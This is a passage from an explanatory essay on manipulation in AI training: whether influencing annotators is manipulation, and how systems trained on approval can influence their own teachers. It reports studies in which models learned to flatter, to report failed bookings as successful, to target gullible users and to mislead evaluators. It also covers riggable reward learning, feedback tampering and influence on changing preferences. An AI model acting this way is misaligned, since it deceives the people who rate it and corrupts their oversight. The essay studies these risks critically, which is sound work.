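A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward in training. For example, annotators create an incentive for flattery if they give flattering replies higher marks. An incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. The system may never learn to act on it, and a system without one can still pick up manipulative habits by imitating human writing, or manipulate by chance.

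Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This doesn't require consciousness. They suggest checking whether the behaviour changes when its effects on people change. For example, the chatbot could be retrained with annotators who dislike praise. If it stops praising them and starts deferring to their opinions, flattery begins to look like a means to approval. If it keeps praising everyone, it may have copied a habit.

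Covertness is the degree to which someone is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. It is hard to measure, partly because asking people whether a chatbot influenced them can nudge them towards saying yes. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as steering that is covert and also aims at an objective the user can't see. For example, an annotator might notice that a chatbot is being charming without realising that it was trained to win her approval.

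To judge whether a system harmed an annotator, we need to compare her with how she would have been without it. Her earlier self is the wrong baseline because people change anyway, often for the better. Carroll and colleagues describe attempts to estimate how people would have changed without the system, which is much harder than comparing them with their earlier selves. An annotator who becomes slightly vainer over a week is hardly harmed, but people who later ask the chatbot about their business plans may lose much more if they get praise where they needed criticism.

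The same four features help assess the reworded question, although Carroll and colleagues didn't develop them for human designers. The designers have a motive, intend the effect and don't mention it, but the annotator ends up almost no worse off. The rewording therefore wouldn't count as manipulation under a definition that requires harm to the person influenced, but it might under one based on covertness.

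### Is an unexplained rewording manipulation?

The argument that it is can be set out as follows.

1. The designers chose the new wording because they expected it to change the annotators' answers.
2. The annotators didn't know this, and couldn't easily have found out, because each of them saw only one version.
3. The wording changed their answers without giving them a reason to answer differently.
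4. Deliberately changing people's judgements in a hidden way that gives them no reasons is manipulation.
5. Therefore the designers manipulated the annotators.

The usual objection, which also came up with constructed preferences, is that every wording has some influence. Some defenders of nudges conclude from this that deliberately choosing a frame isn't manipulative, and Sunstein insists that "framing is not the same as manipulation".

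The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this with an example. Jones can't help bumping into people on a crowded subway car, but he uses this as cover to knock a rival out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late for a job interview. The designers likewise had to word the question somehow, but they chose this wording for its effect.

This reply removes an excuse, but it doesn't show that the rewording resembles what Jones did. Designers who replace a vague question with a clear one also choose the new wording for its effect, since they want to prevent misreadings. The argument therefore depends mainly on the third premise, which isn't true of every rewording. For example, "Which path reflects better decision-making?" specifies what the annotator should judge. If she now answers differently, she has a good reason, because she is answering a different question.

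Suppose instead that a company has been asking annotators which of two replies they would keep. It discovers that asking which one they would reject makes them look for faults, which counts against longer replies. Rejecting one of two replies is the same choice as keeping the other, so the new question gives the annotator no reason to change her mind. If the company switches questions because it wants shorter replies to win, and doesn't say so, all the argument's premises hold. The argument therefore applies to wording that exploits a framing effect, but not to wording that openly asks something else.

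Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used wording of the second kind, and their question about decision-making had no detectable effect. Under the hidden-influence account, an attempt that changes nobody's answer is at most attempted manipulation. Klenk's definition applies to the influencer's action, so an attempt can be manipulation even if it fails.

Even where the argument succeeds, the wrong may be slight. Susser and colleagues think that manipulation mainly damages autonomy, a person's ability to make her own decisions for her own reasons. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues in reply that nobody can assume a technology does this without testing it. The philosopher Sarah Buss adds that manipulated people still make their own choices. Rewording a question about back pain advice probably reduces an annotator's autonomy very little. Mills better explains what is wrong with it. She says that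 a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", and an annotator could resent the company for using reasons on her in this way even if she lost nothing by it.

Many philosophers think manipulation can be wrong to some degree and still be justified by what it achieves. A hidden frame that corrected a dangerous bias might be justified in this way. But on this view designers should prefer an honest method if one is available, and here that usually takes a sentence or two of explanation. If explaining in advance would spoil the measurement, they can explain afterwards and let people withdraw their answers.

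### Disclosure, consent and pay

On the hidden-influence account, disclosed influence is by definition not manipulation. Once the company tells annotators that it asks about rejecting replies because this makes people look for faults, the influence is no longer hidden, and a thoughtful annotator can try to allow for it.

Klenk describes Zaire, who works in online marketing and has no plans to have children. As she nears thirty, she sees more and more adverts for baby products. She knows why they are there and tries to ignore them, but still begins to doubt her decision. An annotator who knows why the company chose the film about the dead patient may be just as unable to ignore it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) makes a compatible point, accepting covertness as a good proxy for manipulation on average but warning that relying on it sometimes backfires.

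People also have to read a disclosure for it to inform them. In Treiman and colleagues' consent experiment, most participants agreed to let an AI learn from their choices without reading how it would use those choices.

Consent protects the annotator more than disclosure does, because she can refuse. But it covers only the influence she knows about. A clause saying that the company may vary its questions probably covers mild rewording, but it hardly covers a campaign to change what she cares about. How the company gets her consent also matters. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation invalidates a patient's consent. If a flattering chatbot charms annotators into accepting more influence, their acceptance can't justify the flattery.

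Pay compensates people for their time and makes it reasonable to expect them to follow instructions. But it doesn't make a misleading fact-check less misleading, and it can make consent less free, because refusing may mean losing the job. Patricia Greenspan suggests that when manipulation is wrong, it is because it breaks the terms of a relationship. This fits annotation well, because someone hired to apply a policy has agreed to let the company correct her labels, but not to let it change what she values outside work.

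Even if the company's annotators know about every influence, agree to it freely and earn good money, other people may still have a complaint. Gârbacea (2026) observes in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that developers train models on the preferences of a few thousand people and deploy them to billions. Those users didn't agree to the influence, and the annotators can't waive the complaint for them, just as a witness who is happy with his bribe can't forgive it on behalf of the defendant.

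If the company presents the labels as evidence of what these users want, it has misrepresented the users. It hasn't manipulated them, because it hasn't steered any of their decisions. The philosopher Sophie Gibert argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong only because it infringes some other right, not because it is manipulation. That may be too sweeping in general, but it describes the users' position quite well.

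Companies that steer annotators' answers may also get a worse chatbot. Sunstein argues in *Manipulation as Theft* that manipulation replaces people's choices with those of outsiders, who probably know less about those people's lives. Companies ask for feedback partly because an annotator with back trouble may know things about living with it that the designers don't. If they steer her answer, they mostly get back what they already believed.

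The strength of the users' complaint depends on the annotator's role. If she is only a stand-in for the designers, users have little to object to unless the company claims that her labels show what the public wants. If she serves as a representative, with the authority that Coyne describes, the company wrongs the people she represents by steering her, even if she agreed to it. The company would then have to disclose the influence to them as well as to her.

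### What the rules cover

While the European Union was drafting its AI Act, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* proposed using incentives, intent and covertness to decide which techniques are "purposefully manipulative". The Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour, or with that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission explained that the ban can cover a system that learned to manipulate people without anyone intending it.

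The Act's ban combines several of the philosophers' ideas, but it doesn't cover hidden influence or damaged reasoning without serious harm. An unexplained rewording would almost certainly fall outside it. Instruction sheets and pay usually don't involve an AI system using a technique on anyone, because people write the sheets and set the pay. A chatbot that flatters annotators comes closer to what the ban covers. However, the Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, when much annotation happens. A company that collects ratings from users of a released product can't rely on that exemption in the same way.

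Developers' rules set a lower threshold for what counts as manipulation. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound argument and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant, and not to exploit psychological weaknesses. It treats any influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. The condition on emotional appeals resembles Noggle's 1996 test, and the warning sign resembles the account of manipulation as hidden influence. In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to steer users in pursuit of the models' own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation or by concealing relevant facts, and not to be sycophantic.

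Under both documents, flattering annotators would count against a chatbot, since an annotator talking to a model is in much the same position as a user. But the documents govern what the models do, and neither sets rules for how the companies should word a question to an annotator or whether they may pay her only for agreeing with them.

Sunstein (2025) argues in *The Right Not To Be Manipulated* for a moral right against manipulation, but he wants the law to begin with the most egregious practices because a vague ban could prohibit too much. In the preface to his book *Manipulation*, he limits the legal right to cases that do real harm. Secretly reworded questions are unlikely to be among those cases, although they could still infringe the moral right.

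## When the learning system can influence its own teachers

Flattering annotators can raise a chatbot's scores, whether or not the flattery counts as manipulation. A system trained on a person's approval can get more of it by giving answers she likes better or by changing her preferences to favor the answers it already gives. Suppose an annotator approves only of careful replies about back pain, which the system gets right 40% of the time. Reassuring replies are easier, and it gets those right 95% of the time. If reading hundreds of them leads her to want reassurance instead, her approval rate can rise from 40% to 95% without the system becoming more capable.

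Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, trace the problem to learning a reward function while maximising it. The system can then treat the person's feedback as something else to optimise. If it started maximising only after the learning was over, it couldn't change what it had learned.

### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

In the paper's running example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the answer as final. Banking is easier, so the banker reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1. Whether asking counts as learning depends on what the parents would say.

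| What the parents would say | Expected reward from asking the mother | From asking the father | Kind of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| They always agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each says "banker" or "doctor" with equal probability, independently | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor" | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

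When the parents always agree, there is a fact about the right career, and the child can learn it from either parent. When the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor", the child's choice of parent determines the career. When their answers are independent, neither parent is more likely than the other to name a particular career. But whenever they disagree, the choice of parent still determines the career, so there was no fact for the child to discover.

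Formally, a learning process takes the complete record h of actions and observations and gives each reward function R a probability. The process is uninfluenceable if those probabilities could have come from ordinary inference about the world:

P(R | h) = sum over all possible worlds μ of [P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)]

Here P(R | μ) is the probability that R is the right reward function in world μ, and P(μ | h) is the probability of that world given the record h. The system's actions can affect how much it learns about which world it is in, but they can't affect which reward function is right in each world.

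Unriggability is a weaker condition about averages. Let e(h) be the average of the reward functions that the process might select after record h, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if, from any point in the episode, the quantity

sum over all complete records h of [P(h | record so far, π) × e(h)]

is the same for every policy π, meaning every way the system could choose its actions. If some policy changes it, the process is riggable. In a comment on Armstrong (2020), in *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, Ryan Carey suggested a simpler way to put the difference. Roughly, an uninfluenceable process leaves the system no effect on the reward function in any individual case, and an unriggable one leaves it no effect on average.

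A system can reverse its goal even when its average effect on the learned reward is zero. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a system plays white or black at chess, and the system earns 1 if its own side wins. One reward function therefore rewards a win for white, and the other a win for black. Before the toss, the system may swap the two functions, so that it earns 1 if its opponent wins. Each function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing is much easier than winning, so the best policy is to swap the functions and lose on purpose.

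Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. They also prove a partial converse, that any unriggable process leads to the same behaviour as some uninfluenceable one if the set of possible worlds is large enough. But the facts that the uninfluenceable process would be learning can be odd. For example, if the parents' answers are independent, the right reward function in a world where both say "banker" could be one and a half times the banker function minus half the doctor function.

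A riggable process can lead a learner to choose an action that is worse by every reward function it might learn. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career is right, and that she always says "banker" while the father always says "doctor". The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point available through the father. Asking the father would have left the child with 10 points instead of 9 by the banker function, and 1 instead of 0 by the doctor function. The child asks the mother anyway because her answer selects the function that awards more points. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never causes this kind of loss, and that a riggable one always would under some relabelling of its reward functions.

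### Asking what the person would have said

They propose that the system learn what the person would have said if it had followed some fixed default policy. Their example is a reward function in an envelope. The system can't influence the function if someone wrote it an hour ago, but it can write its own if someone will write it an hour from now. If the target is what would have been in the envelope had nobody switched the system on, the system can still slip in a note, but the note is no evidence about the target.

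The researchers tested this in a small grid where money gave a banker a reward of 10, a stethoscope gave a doctor a reward of 1, and every move reduced the reward by 0.1. The father stood closer than the mother. The default policy was to walk to the mother, so her answer counted as correct.

| Parents' answers | What the ordinary learner does | Reward by its own reckoning | Reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual learner's reward |
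|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary learner has enough information to predict the answer. But its reward function stays half banker and half doctor until it asks, and it never asks because half of 10 is much better than 1. A chatbot could do something similar by steering users away from subjects where they would rate it poorly.

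The remedy has considerable drawbacks. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process which people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. To avoid that, designers would have to settle many details in advance, including what counts as "asking" and "a parent", and would lose much of their chance to correct mistakes later. The system would also have to estimate the answers an annotator would have given if she had never met it. Those answers wouldn't reflect the medical study it found for her, so the remedy would discard improvements in her judgement along with distortions.

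### Tampering with feedback

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) treats the same problem as feedback tampering, which *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) defines as influencing the users who train a learned reward model. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering from gaming a reward function. A system that writes long replies because annotators mistake length for quality is gaming the reward by exploiting their existing standard. It would be tampering if its replies changed that standard, for example by making annotators care less about accuracy.

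They define a system as having an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise the reward it observes. They draw diagrams of what affects what, and look for a path from the system's actions through the feedback to its reward. Influencing the feedback can raise the reward only if such a path exists, and even then it depends on how people actually respond. Their analysis covers systems that learn while in use. They expect much of it to carry over to training in separate phases, which is closer to how developers do RLHF, but they leave the details open.

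A system may also gain by interfering with another system's teacher. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2022) describes a hypothetical case in which two people want different mixes of two vaccines, and each has an AI that learns what to make from its owner's statements. One AI can get more of its owner's mix by poisoning the other person, so that she gives no feedback and her AI never learns what she wanted. Ward proposes building in the assumption that all humans have similar values. The other person's statements then carry information about the AI's own goal, so it has a reason to listen to them. Rohin Shah objected that this is temporary at best, because the AI loses that reason once it has learned what it can. Ward had raised the same problem and suggested keeping the AI uncertain for longer.

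Ward also proves a result that bears on using human feedback as ground truth. If a manipulator could make a person behave in any way, and doesn't care which people end up behaving in which way, then an observer can learn nothing about that person's preferences from their behaviour. This holds even if no manipulation took place, as long as the observer can't tell whether it did. Real influence is much weaker, so real feedback loses only some of its value, but it is hard to say how much without knowing how the influence works.

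### Why no intention is needed

Training can produce the same result without any planning by the system, even though the word "goal" suggests planning. A simple method keeps the replies that users approved of and teaches the system to write more like them. Suppose that a tenth of its replies flatter the user, and that users approve of 80% of those and 60% of the rest. Flattering replies then make up 13% of the approved set. If every round starts from the mix the last one produced, their share reaches about two thirds after ten rounds, even if nobody asked for flattery and the system has no concept of vanity.

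For the same reason, training favours replies that change the user, as long as the change comes soon enough to affect a rating that is credited to the reply. It therefore matters a good deal how long after a reply ratings still count towards it.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when ratings reward bad behaviour. They trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in repeated rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The conversations covered emotional support, travel bookings, advice on risky choices and politics. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging harmful plans, reporting failed bookings as successful and agreeing with extreme political opinions. For the emotional support conversations, the researchers then made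 most of the simulated users sensible and left a few gullible. Even when only 2% were gullible, the model learned to recognise them from background details and behaved badly only with them.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no deterioration. Filtering the training conversations with an AI judge helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows what training does with exploitable ratings, but not how many real people give them. Most of the simulated users also had fixed dispositions, so the model mainly learned to exploit existing weaknesses. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update a few months later suggested that real ratings can have a similar effect, though that change affected users in general.

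Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used real evaluators. They trained small models with ordinary RLHF methods on reading comprehension and programming tasks whose answers the researchers could check. Thirty-five people then judged the reading answers, with three minutes per answer, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes per program. Training raised human approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. With a reward model based on public votes comparing chatbots, evaluators accepted 70% of wrong reading answers after training, up from 47%.

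No human read the answers during this training. The reward signals had the same weaknesses as the evaluators, so optimising for those signals produced answers that also fooled people. The evaluators formed false beliefs about particular answers, but there is no reason to think their values changed. The evaluators would presumably have done better with more time, and the models were weak by current standards.

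Later work studied the preference data itself rather than misleading answers. *Alignment Tampering*, a 2026 ICML paper, reports that RLHF can amplify a model's biases when its biased replies are also its better ones, because annotators choose them for quality and the labels don't record why. Existing safeguards didn't fully prevent this without making the replies worse.

### How far AI moves human judgement

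Annotators increasingly start from an AI's suggestion instead of a blank form. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly read off company tables. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and planted errors in them. People caught 82% of misspelled numbers but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules.

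Some participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct entries, and their overall accuracy was about the same as the others' (68% against 66%). People who liked AI missed more errors than sceptics did. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no clear difference, and neither did seeing three wrong suggestions at the start. Everyone saw suggestions, so the study can't show how people would have done without them. It does show that adding one box to a form changes how much of the AI's output reviewers accept. Designers decide whether to include that box, so their influence on reviewers can be hard to separate from the AI's.

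Those participants had an answer they could look up. On policy questions, where no such answer exists, AI can shift people's opinions a long way in the short run. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people discuss UK policies by text with an AI or a human trying to change their minds. On a 100-point scale, the AI moved them about 14 points, elite competitive debaters about 8, and professional canvassers about 7. Coaching from the same AI raised the debaters' effect to nearly 10 points.

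The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Surprisingly, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt the persuader had made things up.

The AI also increased donations. When people were given a £1 bonus and could donate some of it, they gave 21 pence more after talking to the AI than after an unrelated chat, and 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had also dropped, from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

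In these studies, researchers paid people to sit through an argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 registered voters a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The others had an unmodified chatbot, some of whom also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end. In a vote among the participants on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the eight weeks of covert persuasion would have moved the result by 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The single open conversation would have moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, respectively.

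Part of the explanation is that the covert chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people in that group never encountered the subject. But the participants whose habits gave it the most chances had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose habits gave it the fewest, and their views shifted no more. A passing mention may be a weak argument. The covert chatbot typically spent 54 words on the subject in a conversation, compared with 212 for the open one. People also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were a little less willing to keep using it.

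The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards. If that effect faded as much as those Hackenburg and colleagues measured, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.05 within several months, close to the covert result. This fits with *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), which looked beyond the experiments and found no evidence that AI persuasion works in the real world.

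Annotators have less protection than ordinary users, because their job is to read whatever the system writes. An earlier part of the study by Velez and colleagues, which paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot, is closer to their position. The chatbot presented social media either favourably or evenly. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. However, a system in ordinary RLHF is not instructed to push one opinion, and none of these experiments followed annotators through months of work.

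### Why a changed opinion is not yet a changed value

Someone who cares about both poverty and hard work may oppose a universal basic income because she thinks people would stop working. If an AI shows her evidence that they wouldn't, she can change her mind without changing her values. The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments was more persuasive when it made more factual claims, so many participants probably changed their beliefs rather than their values. Some of those new beliefs will have been false. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, but most people can't inspect 37 claims in 15 minutes.

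As with a company's course, a change in values should also affect people's answers to questions the AI never mentioned, such as child benefit. None of the persuasion studies tested for that. The changes in opinion faded, which is evidence against a lasting change in most people's values, and even a lasting shift of 1.9 points could come from people remembering a few facts.

An AI can also make people less sure of their opinions without changing them. In the experiment in *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with an AI reduced people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but an AI instructed to strengthen their views did not manage to do so. A less confident annotator may rely more on how the next question is worded, although the experiment didn't test this.

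### Whether the source matters

Influence from designers can usually be traced. Somebody wrote the instruction sheet, everyone on the project gets the same one, and annotators can read it and object. Influence from a learning system has no author and can differ from person to person, as it did with the gullible 2%. The developer may discover it only by looking for it. Training also pushes this influence in one direction, because it selects for whatever raises approval of the system. A company's course could teach annotators to rate its own chatbot lower, but training on approval will hardly ever do so.

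Suppose two annotators used to prefer reassuring replies about back pain and now prefer candid ones. The first changed after taking a company course, and the second after spending six months comparing replies from a system whose candid answers happened to be better written. Neither heard anything false, and both now give the same labels for the same reasons. It is hard to see why the source should affect whether the change was good or bad for them, since learning that a treatment doesn't work is useful whether a person or a system explains it.

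One difference is whether anything would have stopped the change if it had been for the worse. A teacher who found that candid replies were frightening patients away from treatment could drop the lesson, while training would keep reinforcing the change as long as the ratings rose. The difference isn't strictly between people and machines, since a company that cares only about agreement may also ignore the patients, and a developer can monitor a system and halt its training. But a process that responds only to approval gives the second annotator no assurance that her new view is better, even if it happens to be.

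The first annotator can also ask who decided to change her mind, and why. Nobody decided to change the second annotator's mind, but she can still complain to the company, which chose to train on her ratings and chose what she would read. An employer is responsible for headaches caused by solvent fumes in its workshop even if nobody intended them, and more responsible once staff have reported them. Developers have known since at least 2025 that training on approval can produce flattery, so a company that continues without checking for it can't treat the result as an accident.

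A company that keeps a comparison group out of its course could also keep that group from seeing its system's recent replies. If the group's judgements then diverge from everyone else's, the company knows that it or its system has been changing the people it relies on. It would still have to work out which group's judgement to trust.

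## Whether earlier or later preferences should judge a change

A comparison group can show a company that its annotators' judgements have changed, but not whether the old or the new ones should count. The same question arises about a single person. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, so it soothes her worries, which satisfies her more than nagging would. She ends up eating fast food without guilt and approves of how the assistant treated her, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

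If the earlier Alice is the judge, the assistant failed her. If the later Alice is, it did well.

### Letting the earlier self judge

From age 7 to 24, Derek Parfit wanted most of all to be a poet, and he wanted this whether or not the desire would last. He later lost the desire, but not because he had decided that poetry mattered less. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asks whether the old desire gives him a reason to write poems now. He expects most people to find it hard to believe that it does. Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, has doubts about Parfit's case for ignoring desires we no longer care about. If Parfit is right, a preference doesn't keep its authority just because someone held it first or for a long time.

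Preferences that rest on ideals are different, and Parfit concludes that people should give priority to the ideals they accept now. In an example he takes from Thomas Nagel, a young man values spontaneity and frequent risks, and predicts that in twenty years he will value security and status. If he thinks those future values are worthless, he can't rationally give them the same weight as his present ones. He might reply that he expects to grow wiser. But if he can already say which belief he will come to hold, and thinks it will be better justified, he has in effect already changed his mind.

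Judging a change by what a person accepts now works when she is making her own decision, because "now" is the moment she decides. It helps an assistant much less, since what Alice accepts keeps changing over the ten years it serves her, partly because of what the assistant does.

### Letting the later self judge

A nudge changes the way a choice is presented without removing any options, for example by listing healthy dishes first on a menu. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized nudges, want them to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves" (2008 book, quoted in Sugden). This standard is meant to stop officials from imposing their own idea of a good life.

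The "as judged by themselves" standard works best when people already know what they want. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, adds cases where a nudge helps people overcome a lack of self-control. He concedes that the standard is ambiguous where the nudge itself shapes the later preference. In one of his examples, Thomas is deciding whether to have an operation and will be happy with his decision whichever way his doctor nudges him. Both nudges meet the standard, so the doctor can't use it to choose between them.

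In a reply quoted in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, the economist Robert Sugden rejects two ways of rescuing the standard. The first is to ask what Thomas would prefer if neither biases nor the doctor's wording influenced him. Sugden thinks psychology gives no grounds for assuming that people have such latent preferences. The second, which Sunstein uses, is to rely on what Thomas prefers afterwards. Sugden thinks this wrongly treats the nudge as a change in preference, when the doctor may only have drawn Thomas's attention to the benefits. If so, Thomas's approval may depend on what he is thinking about when asked, much like the constructed preferences of annotators.

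Some choices lead to experiences that change what a person values, which the philosopher L. A. Paul calls personally transformative. She and Sunstein worried about how the standard would apply to nudges towards such experiences. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) illustrates the worry with a government that nudges a man into adopting a child, although he would rather stay child-free. He comes to love the child and is glad of the nudge, so the nudge meets the standard, even though it produced the approval that now justifies it.

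The fact that someone will be sincerely glad of a choice afterwards can be a poor reason to make it. In a case that Pettigrew adapts from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, Deborah has a virus, and a child she conceives now would very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the risk disappears. She should wait, even though if she doesn't, she will love the child she has and wouldn't swap it for another, and so will be glad she didn't wait.

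One could instead require that a person approve of the change both before and after it. This rules out the nudge to adopt, but Pettigrew shows that it allows a different nudge that also seems wrong. Suppose a woman values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If she adopts, those values will fall to 12 and 8. She prefers parenthood at both times, so the nudge meets the requirement, even though it takes her from a life she values highly to one she hardly values at all. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers the opposite problem. A person who marries will prefer being single, and a person who stays single will prefer being married, so neither choice will have the person's approval afterwards.

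### Weighing past, present and future selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew suggests that a person is like a committee of past, present and future selves, and that the present self should decide on behalf of all of them. Each self puts a value on a possible life, and the present self takes a weighted average of these values.

| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before the decision | 12 | 8 |
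| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before the decision | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

Suppose each person gives their present self three quarters of the weight. For the happy parent, adopting scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38. Staying child-free scores 12, because in that life his values never change. For the unhappy parent, adopting scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, and staying child-free scores 120. Pettigrew calls a nudge legitimate if the weighted totals favour it both before and after it. He therefore allows the government to nudge the happy parent, but not the unhappy one.

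People are obliged to give every self some weight, unless they find its values morally abhorrent, and they might owe more to a past self who made sacrifices for them. Once they have met these obligations, they are free to favour selves they recognise as their own.

The weights have little effect on the result for the happy parent, because his future self is so enthusiastic that adopting wins as soon as that self gets more than one thirtieth of the weight. An AI that could make its users wildly enthusiastic about something could pass the test in the same way. Adding the scores also makes sense only if an 8 from a child-free man and a 128 from a devoted father measure the same thing.

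Pettigrew limits the danger by requiring the nudger to use the person's own weights. If she hasn't set any, the nudger needs strong evidence of how she would set them. Without that requirement, he thinks, a government could shape its citizens' aims, which he compares to mandating party propaganda in schools. He has the same worry about other actors with very significant power over people's lives. Some AI companies could come to fit that description. Pettigrew admits that the knowledge he requires is hard to get.

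### A reward function that can move

Carroll and colleagues put the problem into the mathematics that designers use to train AI systems. A standard decision process consists of states of the world, actions, rules for how actions change the state, and one reward function. Their dynamic-reward version adds a set of "cognitive states", each written θ, which cover whatever affects a person's evaluations, including her beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world:

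the chance of reaching state s′ and cognitive state θ′ depends on s, θ and the action a

This differs from riggable learning, in which a system influences what it learns about a person's goals, because here the person herself may change.

A setting is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his original outlook. The original Bob gives each step 10 points without conspiracies and −100 with them. The influenced Bob gives each step −100 points without them and 100 with them. Over three steps, the totals are as follows.

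| Who judges | Never show conspiracies | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| The original Bob | 30 | −300 |
| The influenced Bob | −300 | 300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 30 | 100 |

In the last row, the first conspiracy scores −100, because the original Bob judges it, and every later one scores 100. Over two steps, influencing Bob totals 0, while leaving him alone totals 20. Over three steps, influencing him totals 100, compared with 30 for leaving him alone, and the gap grows with every further step.

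To tell whether a system influenced Bob, we need to know how he would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues call this his natural reward evolution, meaning the probabilities of the paths his reward function could take if the system did nothing. A policy influences him if it alters those probabilities. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best by that objective influences him. The definition covers accidental side effects because it doesn't require the system to aim at changing anyone.

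Most people will probably side with the original Bob. But Carroll and colleagues describe a second case with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. When she is tired she hates being nudged, but when she is energised she wants the AI to nudge her even on her tired days. Many people would side with the energised Diana, whom the AI's influence produced, though others would say the AI should leave her in peace. If the right answers for Bob and Diana differ, no formula that uses only these numbers can give both.

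### Eight answers to who should judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, mostly by whose reward function scores each step. In their adaptation of Parfit's poet example, Derek's greatest ambition is to write poetry, but he doesn't pursue it. An AI could motivate him to become a poet, but he would then be miserable.

| Objective | Who judges each step | Show Bob conspiracies? | Push Derek into poetry? | Main weakness |
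|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person as they are at that step | Yes, given three steps | No | Rewards turning people into easier judges |
| Final | The person as they are at the end | Yes, even with one step | Yes, until the last step | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial | The person as they were at the start | No | Yes | Can lock in the starting preferences |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the AI | No | Yes | Gives up on improving on that natural course |
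| Constrained real-time | The person at that step, provided the AI leaves their natural evolution unchanged | No | No | Often allows little besides inaction |
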